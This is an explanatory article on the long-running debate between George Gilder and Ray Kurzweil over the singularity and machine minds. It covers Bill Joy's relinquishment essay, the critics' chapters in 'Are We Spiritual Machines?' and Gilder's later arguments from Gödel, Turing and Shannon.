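# George Gilder and Ray Kurzweil: their debate over the singularity since 1998

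## The 1998 Telecosm panel and the dispute over dangerous technology

George Gilder and Ray Kurzweil are American writers on technology who have argued since the late 1990s over whether machines will equal and then surpass the human mind. They are friends, and much of the argument has taken place at conferences Gilder ran.

Gilder, born in 1939, first became known for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a popular defence of supply-side economics. He then turned to microchips and communications networks, and also co-founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Kurzweil, born in 1948, is primarily an inventor. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with dozens of patents, on electronic synthesizers, early text-recognition software and devices for the blind. It dates his start to 1960,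 when he built a "computer-like device" for a school science fair at age twelve.

Before their dispute, Gilder contributed an essay to Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which combined Kurzweil's own chapters with pieces by other writers. Gilder's essay, "A Technology of Liberation", was an optimistic piece about the microchip and individual freedom.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put forward the thesis that Gilder came to oppose. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a critic of the book, summarised it in an October 1999 essay, which he later quoted at length in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* According to Dembski's summary, within about thirty years people will scan their brains, load the result onto a computer and live on as programs, while those who refuse will become "pets" of the new intelligences. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing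 the book for The New York Review of Books, picked out a phrase Kurzweil had italicised, "We will be software, not hardware". Kurzweil later settled on 2029 for human-level machines and about 2045 for what he calls the singularity, when humans merge with machine intelligence far greater than their own.

Gilder had forecast exponential gains in chips, and his best-known rule was that bandwidth would grow at least three times as fast as computer power. But he does not share Kurzweil's expectation that enough computation, properly organised, will yield a mind.

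### Accelerating returns and the arithmetic of the brain

Kurzweil's forecast rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is only the latest part of a much longer curve. In *The 21st Century*, a talk given in November 2000, Kurzweil (2001) described a chart of 49 computers that began with the machines of the 1890 US census. Moore's law covered the fifth technology to carry the trend, after relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Any one technology follows an S-curve, like the rabbit population in Australia, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off. But by the time it levels off, engineers are already experimenting with a successor, which keeps the overall curve rising. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be molecular computing in three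 dimensions.

Two feedback loops raise the rate of technological growth. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next one faster, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil treats this acceleration as a continuation of biological evolution. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years by the middle of the century, and about every eleven months by 2000.

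"Law" is a strong word for it, because the chart records what has happened, and the mechanism offered to explain it, though plausible, doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready on time.

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed a target, and he took it from the brain:

- 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron = 10^14 connections working at once
- 10^14 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

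The 200 comes from the reset time of a neural connection, about five milliseconds. In an earlier article, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil compared the total with the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer that handled 128 million connection computations a second. By this comparison, the brain was about 150 million times faster, a gap of 27 doublings. Closing it would take 27 years at one doubling a year, or 54 at one every two years.

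Kurzweil's later dates are also consistent with each other. He expected machines to reach the raw capacity of one brain around 2020, and a thousand dollars of computing to match all human brains by 2050. Going from one brain to ten billion takes 33 doublings. Over thirty years, that is one doubling every eleven months, which is the pace he reports.

Even if the brain does a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil estimates, annual doubling would make up the difference in only ten years. He thinks his estimate errs on the high side, because researchers had reproduced parts of the auditory system with far less computation. A more serious doubt is whether "calculations" is the right unit, since the estimate counts one simple operation per connection per reset and leaves out whatever else happens inside a cell. A machine with the capacity of a brain would also need software. In Edge's interview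 *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was more controversial.

Kurzweil was less careful about progress in general than about computing. He told his audience in 2000 that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the first hundred of those years will take only 20 or 25. If the rate doubles smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30. Kurzweil's figures follow if each decade is counted entirely at the rate reached at its end. Either total would be extraordinary, but a difference of five or ten years matters in an argument about whether a danger is near.

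### The panel at Lake Tahoe

Gilder's September 1998 Telecosm conference, held with Forbes at Lake Tahoe, closed with a panel titled "Spiritual Machines". Kurzweil, whose book was not yet out, gave a talk and then joined the panel, where Searle opposed him. Dembski says that he moderated. He was not a neutral moderator, as he is a senior fellow of Gilder's Discovery Institute and wrote against Kurzweil's thesis the next year.

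There is little record of what the speakers said on stage. Dembski describes the occasion and then turns to the book. The fullest account of the argument comes from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who missed the panel but heard Kurzweil and Searle continue arguing afterwards in the hotel bar. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls Kurzweil saying that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious.

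Neither man places Gilder, the host, on the panel. Joy describes a clash between Kurzweil and Searle, a philosopher who had long disputed Strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed machine can have a conscious mind. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle contended that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

Searle's reply challenges little of Kurzweil's forecast. He could accept every doubling on Kurzweil's chart, and every task that a machine might come to do better than a person, and still deny that the machine was conscious. If he is right, a person who uploads dies and is replaced by a program, so uploading cannot deliver the immortality it promises. But his argument does not make a powerful robot safe, and Joy, who had listened to both men, left worried.

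### Joy's essay and relinquishment

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the bar. One passage that stayed with Joy described a society that drifts into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching their faces. He flew to Los Angeles to discuss the matter with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

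Joy turned his unease into a cover story because he had changed his mind about hardware. He had helped design three microprocessor architectures, and until 1999 he expected Moore's law to run out around 2010 with no obvious successor. Then a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, which is twenty doublings in thirty years, a slower pace than Kurzweil's. His essay appeared in Wired in April 2000, about eighteen months after the conference. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a published panel discussion, Kurzweil remembered the gap as about eight months and said that about ten thousand articles had been written in response.

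The essay argues first that an engineered organism or a nanobot, a hypothetical robot built at the scale of molecules, could copy itself, while a bomb goes off only once. Joy added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause comparable destruction with knowledge alone. He rejected escape into space as a solution because it would not help those left behind. He also considered defensive shields, including the "immune system" against rogue replicators that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed, but thought such a shield might itself attack the biosphere. He saw relinquishment, or giving up research in the fields whose products could destroy humanity, as the remaining option.

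Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and went on running a large secret weapons programme. Joy conceded that the new technologies were mostly commercial, that verification would have to cover companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist the loss of privacy.

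Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy, calling relinquishment of whole fields unrealistic and "basically totalitarian". But he said that when others joined the two of them on a panel, he usually ended up defending Joy, because somebody would deny that the technology could work and the discussion never got further. At Harvard, a Nobel laureate had told them that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was not a bad estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so it would take only 20 or 25 years.

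### The exchange of 2001

Gilder sided with the doubters. He and his colleague Richard Vigilante, a writer and publisher, answered Joy in "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!", published in 2001 in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine that Gilder then owned. Kurzweil replied to them in the same magazine. This was the first direct exchange between Gilder and Kurzweil on the dangers of the technology, and they argued as allies, since neither wanted what Joy wanted.

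Gilder and Vigilante argued that nanobots and machine evolution existed only in computer models, which was a fair description of 2001. A programmer who simulates replicators can give them the raw materials and energy that a real builder would have to find. Later events also support the doubters on timing. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and the period Kurzweil predicted for self-replicating devices ended around 2025, but nobody had by then built the free-living artificial replicator that Joy feared.

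But the fact that nobody has built one bears only on when one might be built. To address whether one could be built at all, Gilder and Vigilante turned to the chip. They pointed out that engineers design chips from the top down, starting with a purpose and working through logic and circuits to the arrangement of matter. Transistors do not organise themselves into a processor by trial and error. If that holds for machines in general, Kurzweil has no grounds for treating technology as a continuation of evolution, and the story of robots that breed their own successors loses the mechanism it depends on.

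This offers some protection against accidents, because it makes a dangerous replicator less likely to arise without anyone meaning to build one. It offers none against malice, because a terrorist is also a designer with a purpose, and Joy had written at length about extreme individuals. It also doesn't help with biology, where evolution long ago produced working replicators that people can modify. Genetic engineering was "already very far along" when Joy wrote, and what he feared most from it, a plague released by accident or on purpose, did not depend on nanobots.

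Gilder and Vigilante's case against the ban was stronger. They argued that an open industry protects people better than a state that forbids research. Part of this case holds whether or not nanobots are possible. A prohibition needs inspectors and secrecy, binds only those who obey it, and stops work that might lead to defences. Kurzweil agreed, and added that a government could not close nanotechnology as a single field because thousands of separate projects arrive at it by making things a little smaller each year. Gilder and Vigilante's claim that openness on balance favours the defender, however, depends on how the technology turns out. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. If he was right, an open industry would make weapons available before defences, and confidence in markets does not answer that objection.

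Kurzweil disagreed with his allies about tactics, telling them that denying the dangers was a poor strategy for preventing a ban. His argument seems stronger than theirs, and it does not depend on his timetable being right. Even a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous replicator within a few decades would justify work on defences, and an industry that had spent those decades calling such a replicator impossible would have prepared none. It would also have little credibility left when the first accident renewed calls for a ban.

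Kurzweil then argued that Gilder, who had built his reputation on telling investors to believe steep curves in chips and bandwidth, should also believe the curve for miniaturisation. Kurzweil put the rate of shrinkage at a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, for both electronic and mechanical devices. For electronics, this is another form of Moore's law, since 5.6 squared is about 31, or about five doublings of the number of parts on a given area in ten years.

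This charge of inconsistency applies to anyone who says that machines will not get that small, but it does not quite answer what Gilder and Vigilante had said about design. A curve of feature sizes predicts how small the parts will be, not whether anyone will know how to assemble them into something that feeds and copies itself. Chipmakers have since made parts well within the nanometre range without producing anything that replicates. Gilder could therefore accept every point on Kurzweil's chart and still object that the trend left out the designer. Searle could likewise accept Kurzweil's trends in 1998, because his objection was that the finished machine would lack consciousness.

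By May 2002, when Darwin Magazine published a piece in which both men discussed defences, neither still considered relinquishment an option. The subject suited Kurzweil better than Gilder. Nobody designs protection against a device that can exist only in a computer model, so discussing defences meant granting, at least for the sake of argument, that someone might one day build it. Neither man had yet answered Joy's objection to shields. A defence able to hunt down replicators throughout the biosphere would have to be about as capable and widespread as the replicators themselves, and someone would have to make sure that it attacked nothing else.

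## The 2002 book Are We Spiritual Machines?

The Discovery Institute published *Are We Spiritual Machines?* a year after Gilder and Kurzweil had argued in *The American Spectator* about which machines engineers could build. The book is about whether any machine could have a mind. Kurzweil opens it with a chapter on his forecast, and four critics respond: Searle, the biochemist Michael Denton, the biologist Thomas Ray and Dembski. Kurzweil answers each of them in a separate chapter. He also answers the introduction, which Gilder wrote with Jay Richards, a philosopher and theologian at the institute.

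The book came out in June 2002. Some listings date it to 2001, probably because Kurzweil announced it for that year, as he did in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Richards was the only editor, and the moderator introduced him that way in the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion of the book that July. Gilder is easy to mistake for a co-editor because he hosted the panel behind the book and co-founded the institute that published it.

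Kurzweil was therefore debating in his opponents' forum, although he had the last word in print. Denton and Dembski both had ties to the institute and its campaign against Darwinism. Searle and Ray did not support that campaign, and Ray mocked it in passing in his chapter, writing that Kurzweil might find physicists who agreed with him about quantum mechanics, just as one could find biologists who believed the biblical story of creation.

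### Gilder and Richards on materialism

Gilder and Richards argue in the introduction that Strong AI matters beyond computer science because it raises questions ranging from technology to theology. Deciding whether a computer could be a person requires a view on what computers will do, what consciousness is, whether people choose freely, and whether anything exists besides matter. They treat the last question as the root of the dispute. If everything that exists is physical, as materialism holds, then the brain is a physical system that somehow produces a mind, and it is hard to see why engineers could never build another. This division puts Searle on the same side as Kurzweil, because both think that physical processes in the brain produce the mind.

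This explains why the institute cared about the subject, but whether materialism is true matters less to the debate than Gilder and Richards suggest. A materialist can deny that a computer program is the right kind of physical process to produce a mind, as Searle does. And someone who believes in an immaterial soul can still expect machines to beat people at chess, medicine or mathematics, since none of these obviously requires a soul.

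Kurzweil answered in a chapter called "The Material World: 'Is That All There Is?'" He prefers to call himself a "patternist". The matter in a human body is replaced quickly, but its arrangement lasts. Kurzweil thinks a mind goes beyond its ingredients in the same way that notes, in the right sequence, become music rather than random sounds. This answers the complaint that materialism reduces people to mere matter, but his position is still materialist, because a pattern in matter is physical.

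Searle had raised another difficulty for patternism in his review for The New York Review of Books, which is that a pattern can have any number of copies. If someone makes a thousand copies of himself, Searle asked, are they all him, and which one votes, owns the house or is married to his wife? When the two men argued over the review in the magazine's letters pages, Kurzweil said that his book had covered such legal issues. But the difficulty is only partly legal, because a court can award the house to one copy without settling whether the person who was scanned has survived.

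The contributors often conflate the question of whether a machine could do what a human mind does with the question of whether it would be conscious. Searle disputes that it would be conscious. Thomas Ray disputes that it could match the mind's abilities, and says almost nothing about consciousness. Denton and Dembski dispute both claims, and it isn't always clear which one a given argument of theirs is meant to refute.

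### Searle and the Chinese Room

Searle's chapter, "I Married a Computer", grew out of the review, and it rests on the argument he first published as Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. His method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is to imagine doing oneself whatever a theory says would create understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the set-up in detail:

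1. A person who reads only English sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside supply a second batch, and rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. They supply a third batch, with further rules for which symbols to hand back in response.
4. Unknown to the person inside, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. The symbols that come back are the answers, and the rules are the program.

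If the rules are good enough, the answers read like those of a native speaker, even though the person still understands no Chinese. The person has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. He argues that a program deals only in syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and that syntax does not by itself supply semantics, or meaning. In his chapter he applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow the program's rules in a locked room and win without knowing they were playing a game.

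Searle accepted that a machine could, in principle, think. He held that certain processes in the brain are sufficient for a mind, and that another device with the same causal powers would have one too. He denied only that a program could supply those powers, whatever computer it ran on.

Kurzweil replied, in "Locked in His Chinese Room", that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the person in the room, who is only the central processor. Any understanding would belong to the whole system of rules, notes and symbols, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a similar objection in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (1999), saying that the argument exposed a wide gap between philosophers' intuitions and the new sciences of mind.

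At Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for the brain, a clerk in Searle's room who carried out one a second would need more than 600 million years to simulate a single second of brain activity. Intuition about a person with a rulebook may therefore be a poor guide to a process of that size. Searle answered the systems reply by having the person memorise all the rules and work outdoors. He argued that there is then no system outside the person, who still doesn't understand Chinese. But that answer works only if the person would know about everything that goes on in their head, which his opponents do not grant.

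Kurzweil also applied Searle's argument to the brain. Excerpts from his reply appeared a year before the book, in Amara Angelica's (2001) post *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*. Searle had written that a computer manipulates symbols that are meaningless in themselves. Kurzweil pointed out that the same is true of a brain, with chemical concentrations in place of symbols, and yet brains understand things. Searle could reply that each of us knows from our own case that brains suffice for understanding, and that we have no such knowledge about programs. This is true, but his argument then depends on the brain's "causal powers", and he never said which of them matter or how to tell whether a machine had them. The Chinese Room gives good reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of understanding, but it is a much weaker proof that no program could ever understand.

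### Denton on organisms and machines

Denton rejected the assumption, which Kurzweil and many biologists share, that organisms are machines. If they were, he reasoned, nothing in principle would prevent engineers from building a machine with every ability an organism has, including thought. He contrasted a watch, whose parts have the same shape before and after assembly, with a protein, which begins as a chain of amino acids and folds itself into a shape in which the position of each part depends on all the others. Organisms also build, maintain and repair themselves, whereas machines need someone else to do so.

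In his chapter "Applying Organic Design Principles to Machines Is Not an Analogy but a Strategy", Kurzweil replied that Denton had described machines only as engineers had built them so far. He argued that nothing prevented engineers from borrowing methods from biology, and that his field, pattern recognition, already used neural networks and algorithms modelled on evolution.

Denton's contrast was accurate for 2002, and most of it still is. No computer grows from a single cell or heals its own circuits. But a list of what machines lack does not show that they must lack it. His best example was protein folding, and in 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. A larger problem is that Denton mostly assumed that thinking depends on the properties he listed, and without showing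 this he could not get from biology to a limit on intelligence. Deep Blue played chess well with no metabolism and no ability to repair itself. His case is stronger against machine consciousness, since every creature known to be conscious is also alive.

Biologists still argue about the contrast between organisms and machines. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) observe that groups of cells use ordinary chemical and electrical events to adapt to new circumstances, but in ways that look quite unlike computation. They propose updating the machine metaphor, and so concede something to both Denton and Kurzweil.

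### Ray on copying a brain into a computer

Thomas Ray, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma known for breeding self-replicating programs, had no objection to materialism, but he criticized the plan of making an intelligent machine by copying a human brain in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*. He compared it to the early days of cinema, when directors used the new medium to reproduce an old one by putting a camera in front of a stage and filming a play. Designers of online worlds repeated the mistake in the 1990s with record shops where visitors had to open a door and walk past the racks, whereas Amazon's website did not imitate a building.

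Thomas Ray's technical objection began with Kurzweil's claim that engineers need not understand the brain, only copy it "connection by connection, synapse by synapse". Ray asked how anyone would copy a serotonin molecule into silicon. The brain is a chemical organ, and while some of its signals cross a single synapse, others, such as nitric oxide and hormones, spread through tissue or blood. Ray argued that a metal sculpture of the brain would have the right shape but do nothing. To make it work, engineers would have to discover what each part contributes and invent an electronic equivalent, which requires the understanding Kurzweil said they didn't need. They also couldn't simply leave out the parts that keep a neuron alive, as Kurzweil suggested, because the membrane that encloses the cell also carries its signals.

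Thomas Ray distinguished between matching a brain's computing power, matching its performance, and computing in a human way. He accepted that computers would reach the brain's power, but argued that performance depended on software, which did not improve at the pace of Moore's law. The largest programs already ran to tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that anyone could manage hundreds of millions. He also thought any intelligence native to the digital medium would be alien, not human-like. He imagined a robot in a world without organic life holding up a flask of methane, ammonia and water and asking whether one could build a computer from it. The robot engineers might propose molecular switches, but they would never think of neurons.

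As an alternative, he proposed wildlife reserves on the internet, where programs could evolve on spare processor time and naturalists could look for useful ones. He acknowledged that digital organisms had never carried more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that digital evolution might, for all he knew, fall ten orders of magnitude short of organic evolution.

Kurzweil replied in "What Turing Fallacy?" that researchers would work out what a region of the brain does and write software that does the same, not build metal copies of its molecules. This plan is sensible, but it abandons his claim that copying the brain could replace understanding it. Thomas Ray had already quoted Kurzweil both describing this plan and making that claim.

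Kurzweil had a better answer on software, and he gave the figures in the July discussion. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 24 million, with half of that describing the brain. This is smaller than many commercial programs. Twelve million bytes cannot list 10^14 connections, because each byte would have to cover about eight million of them. The genome must therefore specify a rough, partly random wiring that learning then refines, and engineers could try to do the same. Denton would object that the calculation leaves out the living cell that reads the genome. It still shows that nobody has to write an intelligent program line by line, and large language models, whose abilities come mainly from training, have confirmed this. They fit neither man's picture of 2002, since they were made without scanning a brain or breeding programs in a reserve.

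### Dembski on spirituality and the first person

Dembski's chapter, "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality", was a shortened version of his 1999 essay. The full essay also criticized Nancey Murphy, a Christian philosopher who holds that people are entirely physical. Dembski complained that Kurzweil "spiritualizes the material" while Murphy "materializes the spiritual". He defined a machine as something that can be completely described by its physical parts and how they interact. If people are machines, he argued, they can be aware of God only through changes in those parts. Dembski thought this a poor substitute for communion with God, and thought that materialists who spoke warmly of spirituality were using the word without its original meaning.

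As an argument about what people are, Dembski's criticism depends on a premise that Kurzweil does not accept. Materialism may well offer less than religion, but that is not evidence that it is false. Kurzweil replied that Dembski's idea of machines as simple and predictable was outdated, and joked that if some immaterial stuff enhanced intelligence, he would like to know where to get it.

Dembski responded to the reply with a more careful statement, *The Primacy of the First Person*, published online in July 2002. He conceded that he had written for readers who already agreed with him and that Kurzweil's claims deserved a more technical answer. He also corrected a misreading of his claim that materialism is predictable. He had meant that it fixes in advance which answers are acceptable, not that material systems can never behave in surprising ways.

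He then broke Kurzweil's case into seven steps, from the evolution of the brain to the programming of a conscious computer. His objections to the early steps were standard in the intelligent design movement, and he admitted that he had gone through them too fast. He presented his other objections as independent of that movement. He supposed that every state of a brain corresponds to a state of some computer, and compared this to a lexicon, which can match every spoken word with a written one without explaining how people communicate. But a lexicon is a fixed list. If the computer's states also followed one another as the brain's do, the computer would give the same answers and write the same music, and the two could differ only in consciousness.

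Dembski's main point concerns consciousness. Kurzweil said that we experience patterns, and Dembski asked who "we" are. Kurzweil had approved of Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simpler agents. Those agents are also patterns, so on this view patterns interpret other patterns and no person appears. Dembski preferred to think of the brain as a text and the mind as its reader. He was right that Kurzweil had not explained the reader, but he didn't explain it either and only declared it basic. The comparison also fits the medical facts badly, because tearing a page doesn't harm the reader, while an anaesthetic or a blow to the head can make a person unconscious.

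Near the end he listed things that evolutionary computation and neural networks had not done, including understanding language above the level of a three-year-old and composing a Chopin prelude. These were testable claims about capability, and language models surpassed a three-year-old's understanding of language long ago.

### The online discussion of July 2002

That month, Richards and Dembski questioned Kurzweil directly in a discussion held by the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design, a group friendly to intelligent design. Richards suggested talking about freedom instead of consciousness. He said that people experience themselves choosing between real alternatives and are more certain of this than of any theory that rules it out. He argued that a computer is not free because it follows its algorithms, and that adding randomness would not make it free.

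Kurzweil agreed that his own free will was apparent to him, but denied that anyone could demonstrate it from outside or use it to tell him apart from an accurate simulation. He expected people to accept machines as conscious and responsible, partly because there would be no clear line between humans and machines. Nobody thinks a person with a cochlear implant is less than human, and further replacements could follow one by one until nothing biological remained. But small steps can add up to a large difference, and Searle had argued years before that a person's experience might fade during such replacement while their behaviour stayed the same. Kurzweil did not claim to have ruled this out. He called his forecast of acceptance a "political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one".

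That is a large concession from someone who expects people to upload themselves. Kurzweil kept to the distinction afterwards. *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017) reproduces a 2006 debate in which he separated apparent consciousness, which a machine needs to pass for human in conversation, from consciousness itself.

Richards also conceded that if there were good reason to think a machine in 2059 was acting freely, he would credit it with real intelligence. But he would then conclude that something more than determinism and randomness was at work in it, so no machine, however impressive, could count against his view that mechanism alone is never free. Dembski asked what in a computation could ground a first-person perspective. Kurzweil answered that a human mind is a coherent organisation and more than a loose association of processes. This describes how a mind holds together but does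 not explain why there should be any experience in it, which was what Dembski wanted to know.

Neither critic changed his mind. Dembski told Evangelicals Now in *Creation questions* (2003) that the age of spiritual machines was "a pipe dream". Looking back in Mind Matters (2019), Richards explained technology as the work of people who are both material and spiritual, and who can create new things because a creative God made them in his image.

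Gilder did not join the discussion. The introduction puts him with Richards and Dembski on consciousness, since if the mind is more than matter, arranging matter well will not produce one. This view gave him much less to say about what computers can do. He later looked for an argument about their limits in the mathematics of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

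## Gilder's case against the singularity from 2018 to 2020

Gilder set out this argument in *Life After Google* (2018) and the much shorter *Gaming AI* (2020), and repeated it in interviews about both books. Kurzweil had been a director of engineering at Google since 2012, and Gilder had come to see the company as the singularity's corporate home. Much of *Life After Google* is about business. It predicts that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, will replace free services and giant data centres. But when Peter Robinson asked him in a 2018 Hoover Institution interview whether machines would merely never be smart enough to erase the difference between computers and people, Gilder said that erasing it was impossible in principle, a claim he could not support just by showing that AI is difficult, expensive or oversold.

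### Google Marxism

Gilder told Robinson that Karl Marx's key error was to believe that the industrial revolution had permanently solved the problem of production, leaving only the division of wealth. He thinks Google's leaders repeat the error with machine learning and robotics by taking their own technology for an "eschaton", a theological term for the end of history. In his account, they expect that most people will then live on beaches on a guaranteed income, while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, fly off to other planets with Elon Musk. In Mind Matters' *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"*, he credited the idea that computers would surpass human minds in every respect to "my friend Ray Kurzweil".

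In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a hostile review of *Life After Google*, David Gerard objects that hardly anyone else regards this as the defining point of Marxism. But Gilder's complaint doesn't depend on Marx. It is that people who build something powerful tend to think history ends with it. One example, from *Gaming AI*, is I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

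Gilder's charge of treating today's chips as final fits Kurzweil badly. Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, every technology reaches its limits and a successor replaces it, which is close to the opposite view. He does expect unaided humans to stop being the main source of invention, which is probably what offends Gilder most, but he expects invention to continue and speed up.

Gilder may well be right that the singularity appeals to rich technologists because it makes their own companies the climax of history. But his own motives are just as easy to question, since he believes that God made people "to be creative and conscious", and a thinking machine would be awkward for that belief. Whether such a machine can exist doesn't depend on either man's motives.

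### Gödel and Turing

Gilder based his argument about the machines themselves on mathematics. He told Robinson that the technologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 2017 to discuss the dangers of AI "forgot Gödel."

Gödel announced his result in 1930 and published it the next year. It concerns formal systems, which have fixed axioms and rules of proof that a mechanical procedure can check. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The system also cannot prove its own consistency.

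In Gilder's version of Gödel's theorem, "any logical system whatsoever" depends on propositions that cannot be proven within it. This is too broad. In the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, for instance, every statement can be proved or disproved. Mathematicians also knew long before Gödel that proofs start from axioms, as Euclid's did.

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can do what any other computing machine does if given that machine's description. He also proved that there are questions no machine can answer. The usual example today is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In a 1939 paper, he supposed that a machine could somehow get answers to such questions from an "oracle". He said nothing more about the oracle except that it "cannot be a machine".

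Gilder takes the oracle to be the programmer. He told Robinson that Turing machines are "dependent on oracles outside the machine to program them". But Turing's oracle answers, without error, an endless range of questions that no machine can answer, and no programmer is known to do that. A programmer supplies a finite list of instructions, and another program can write such a list. Ordinary Turing machines run without an oracle, and Turing showed that there are new questions that even a machine with an oracle can't answer.

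Even correctly stated, these results would count against machine minds only if human minds escaped the same limits. Turing answered this objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". He granted that any particular machine will fail on some questions, but replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines, because another may answer the question that defeated the first.

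The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 tried to supply the missing proof. They argued that for any consistent machine that proves theorems, a mathematician can construct a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove, and can see that the sentence is true. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the machine is consistent, and the machine can itself prove that *if* it is consistent, the sentence is true. For a program as complicated as a brain, nobody would be able to know that it is consistent. Gödel believed that minds do surpass machines, but in a 1951 lecture he claimed only that either they do, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

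Gerard borrows a shorter objection from the logician Torkel Franzén, that Gödel's theorem does not apply to human thought because thought has no fixed language, axioms and rules of inference. A similar objection covers machines that learn, because the theorem limits only consistent systems. A learning machine's circuits follow exact rules, but what it asserts about mathematics can be mistaken or contradictory. Turing recognized this by 1947, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

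Gilder also draws on Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured information by how unexpected a message is. Gilder argues that machines are deterministic, so they produce no surprises unless they break down, and that adding randomness to them is "minus information". In Shannon's mathematics, however, randomness adds information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, the most that a choice between two outcomes can carry, while an outcome known in advance carries none. Gilder is right that randomness isn't creativity, but Shannon wasn't measuring creativity. Surprise also depends on what the observer knows, so a chess program that follows fixed rules can still astonish a grandmaster. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines frequently took him by surprise.

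Gilder's remaining objection concerned consciousness. He told Robinson that Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) was a brilliant account of how to build a speech recogniser, but that it treated consciousness as a by-product of computation, whereas "Consciousness produces thinking." The complaint about Kurzweil's book is fair, since Kurzweil had never explained why computation should produce experience. But Gilder assumes that consciousness produces thinking. In his own book, as Gerard quotes it, he claims that a machine lacks consciousness "by definition", which doesn't settle whether the brain is a machine.

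### The map and the territory

*Gaming AI* starts from the victories of machines at chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. Gilder argues that machines can win because in a game the map is the territory. The stones on a Go board represent nothing beyond the board, so the position and the rules give a program all the information it needs. Because its model leaves nothing out, the program can learn by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

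Outside games, symbols refer to things that can change without notice. Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules* (2020) illustrates this with an accident in which a car's Autopilot probably mistook a truck for an overpass. This difference between games and the world was a good reason in 2020 not to assume that a machine that had mastered Go would soon master medicine.

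It is a weaker reason to think no machine ever could, because a machine with cameras or a laboratory can check its map against the world and correct it. AlphaFold, which *Gaming AI* counts among the successes, had to match the shapes of real proteins. People also know the world through signals and models that sometimes mislead them.

Gilder also draws an argument from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. When someone looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12", the eggs are the object, "12" is the sign, and a third element, the interpretant, connects them. According to Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* (2020), Gilder equates the interpretant with the person who reads the sign, and he argues that AI leaves that person out. But Peirce generally used "interpretant" to mean the effect that a sign produces, such as a further thought or an action,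 and whether that effect requires a conscious person is the question in dispute. Gilder also repeats Searle's point about Deep Blue when he says that AlphaGo doesn't know it is playing a game, which may be true but doesn't prevent it from winning.

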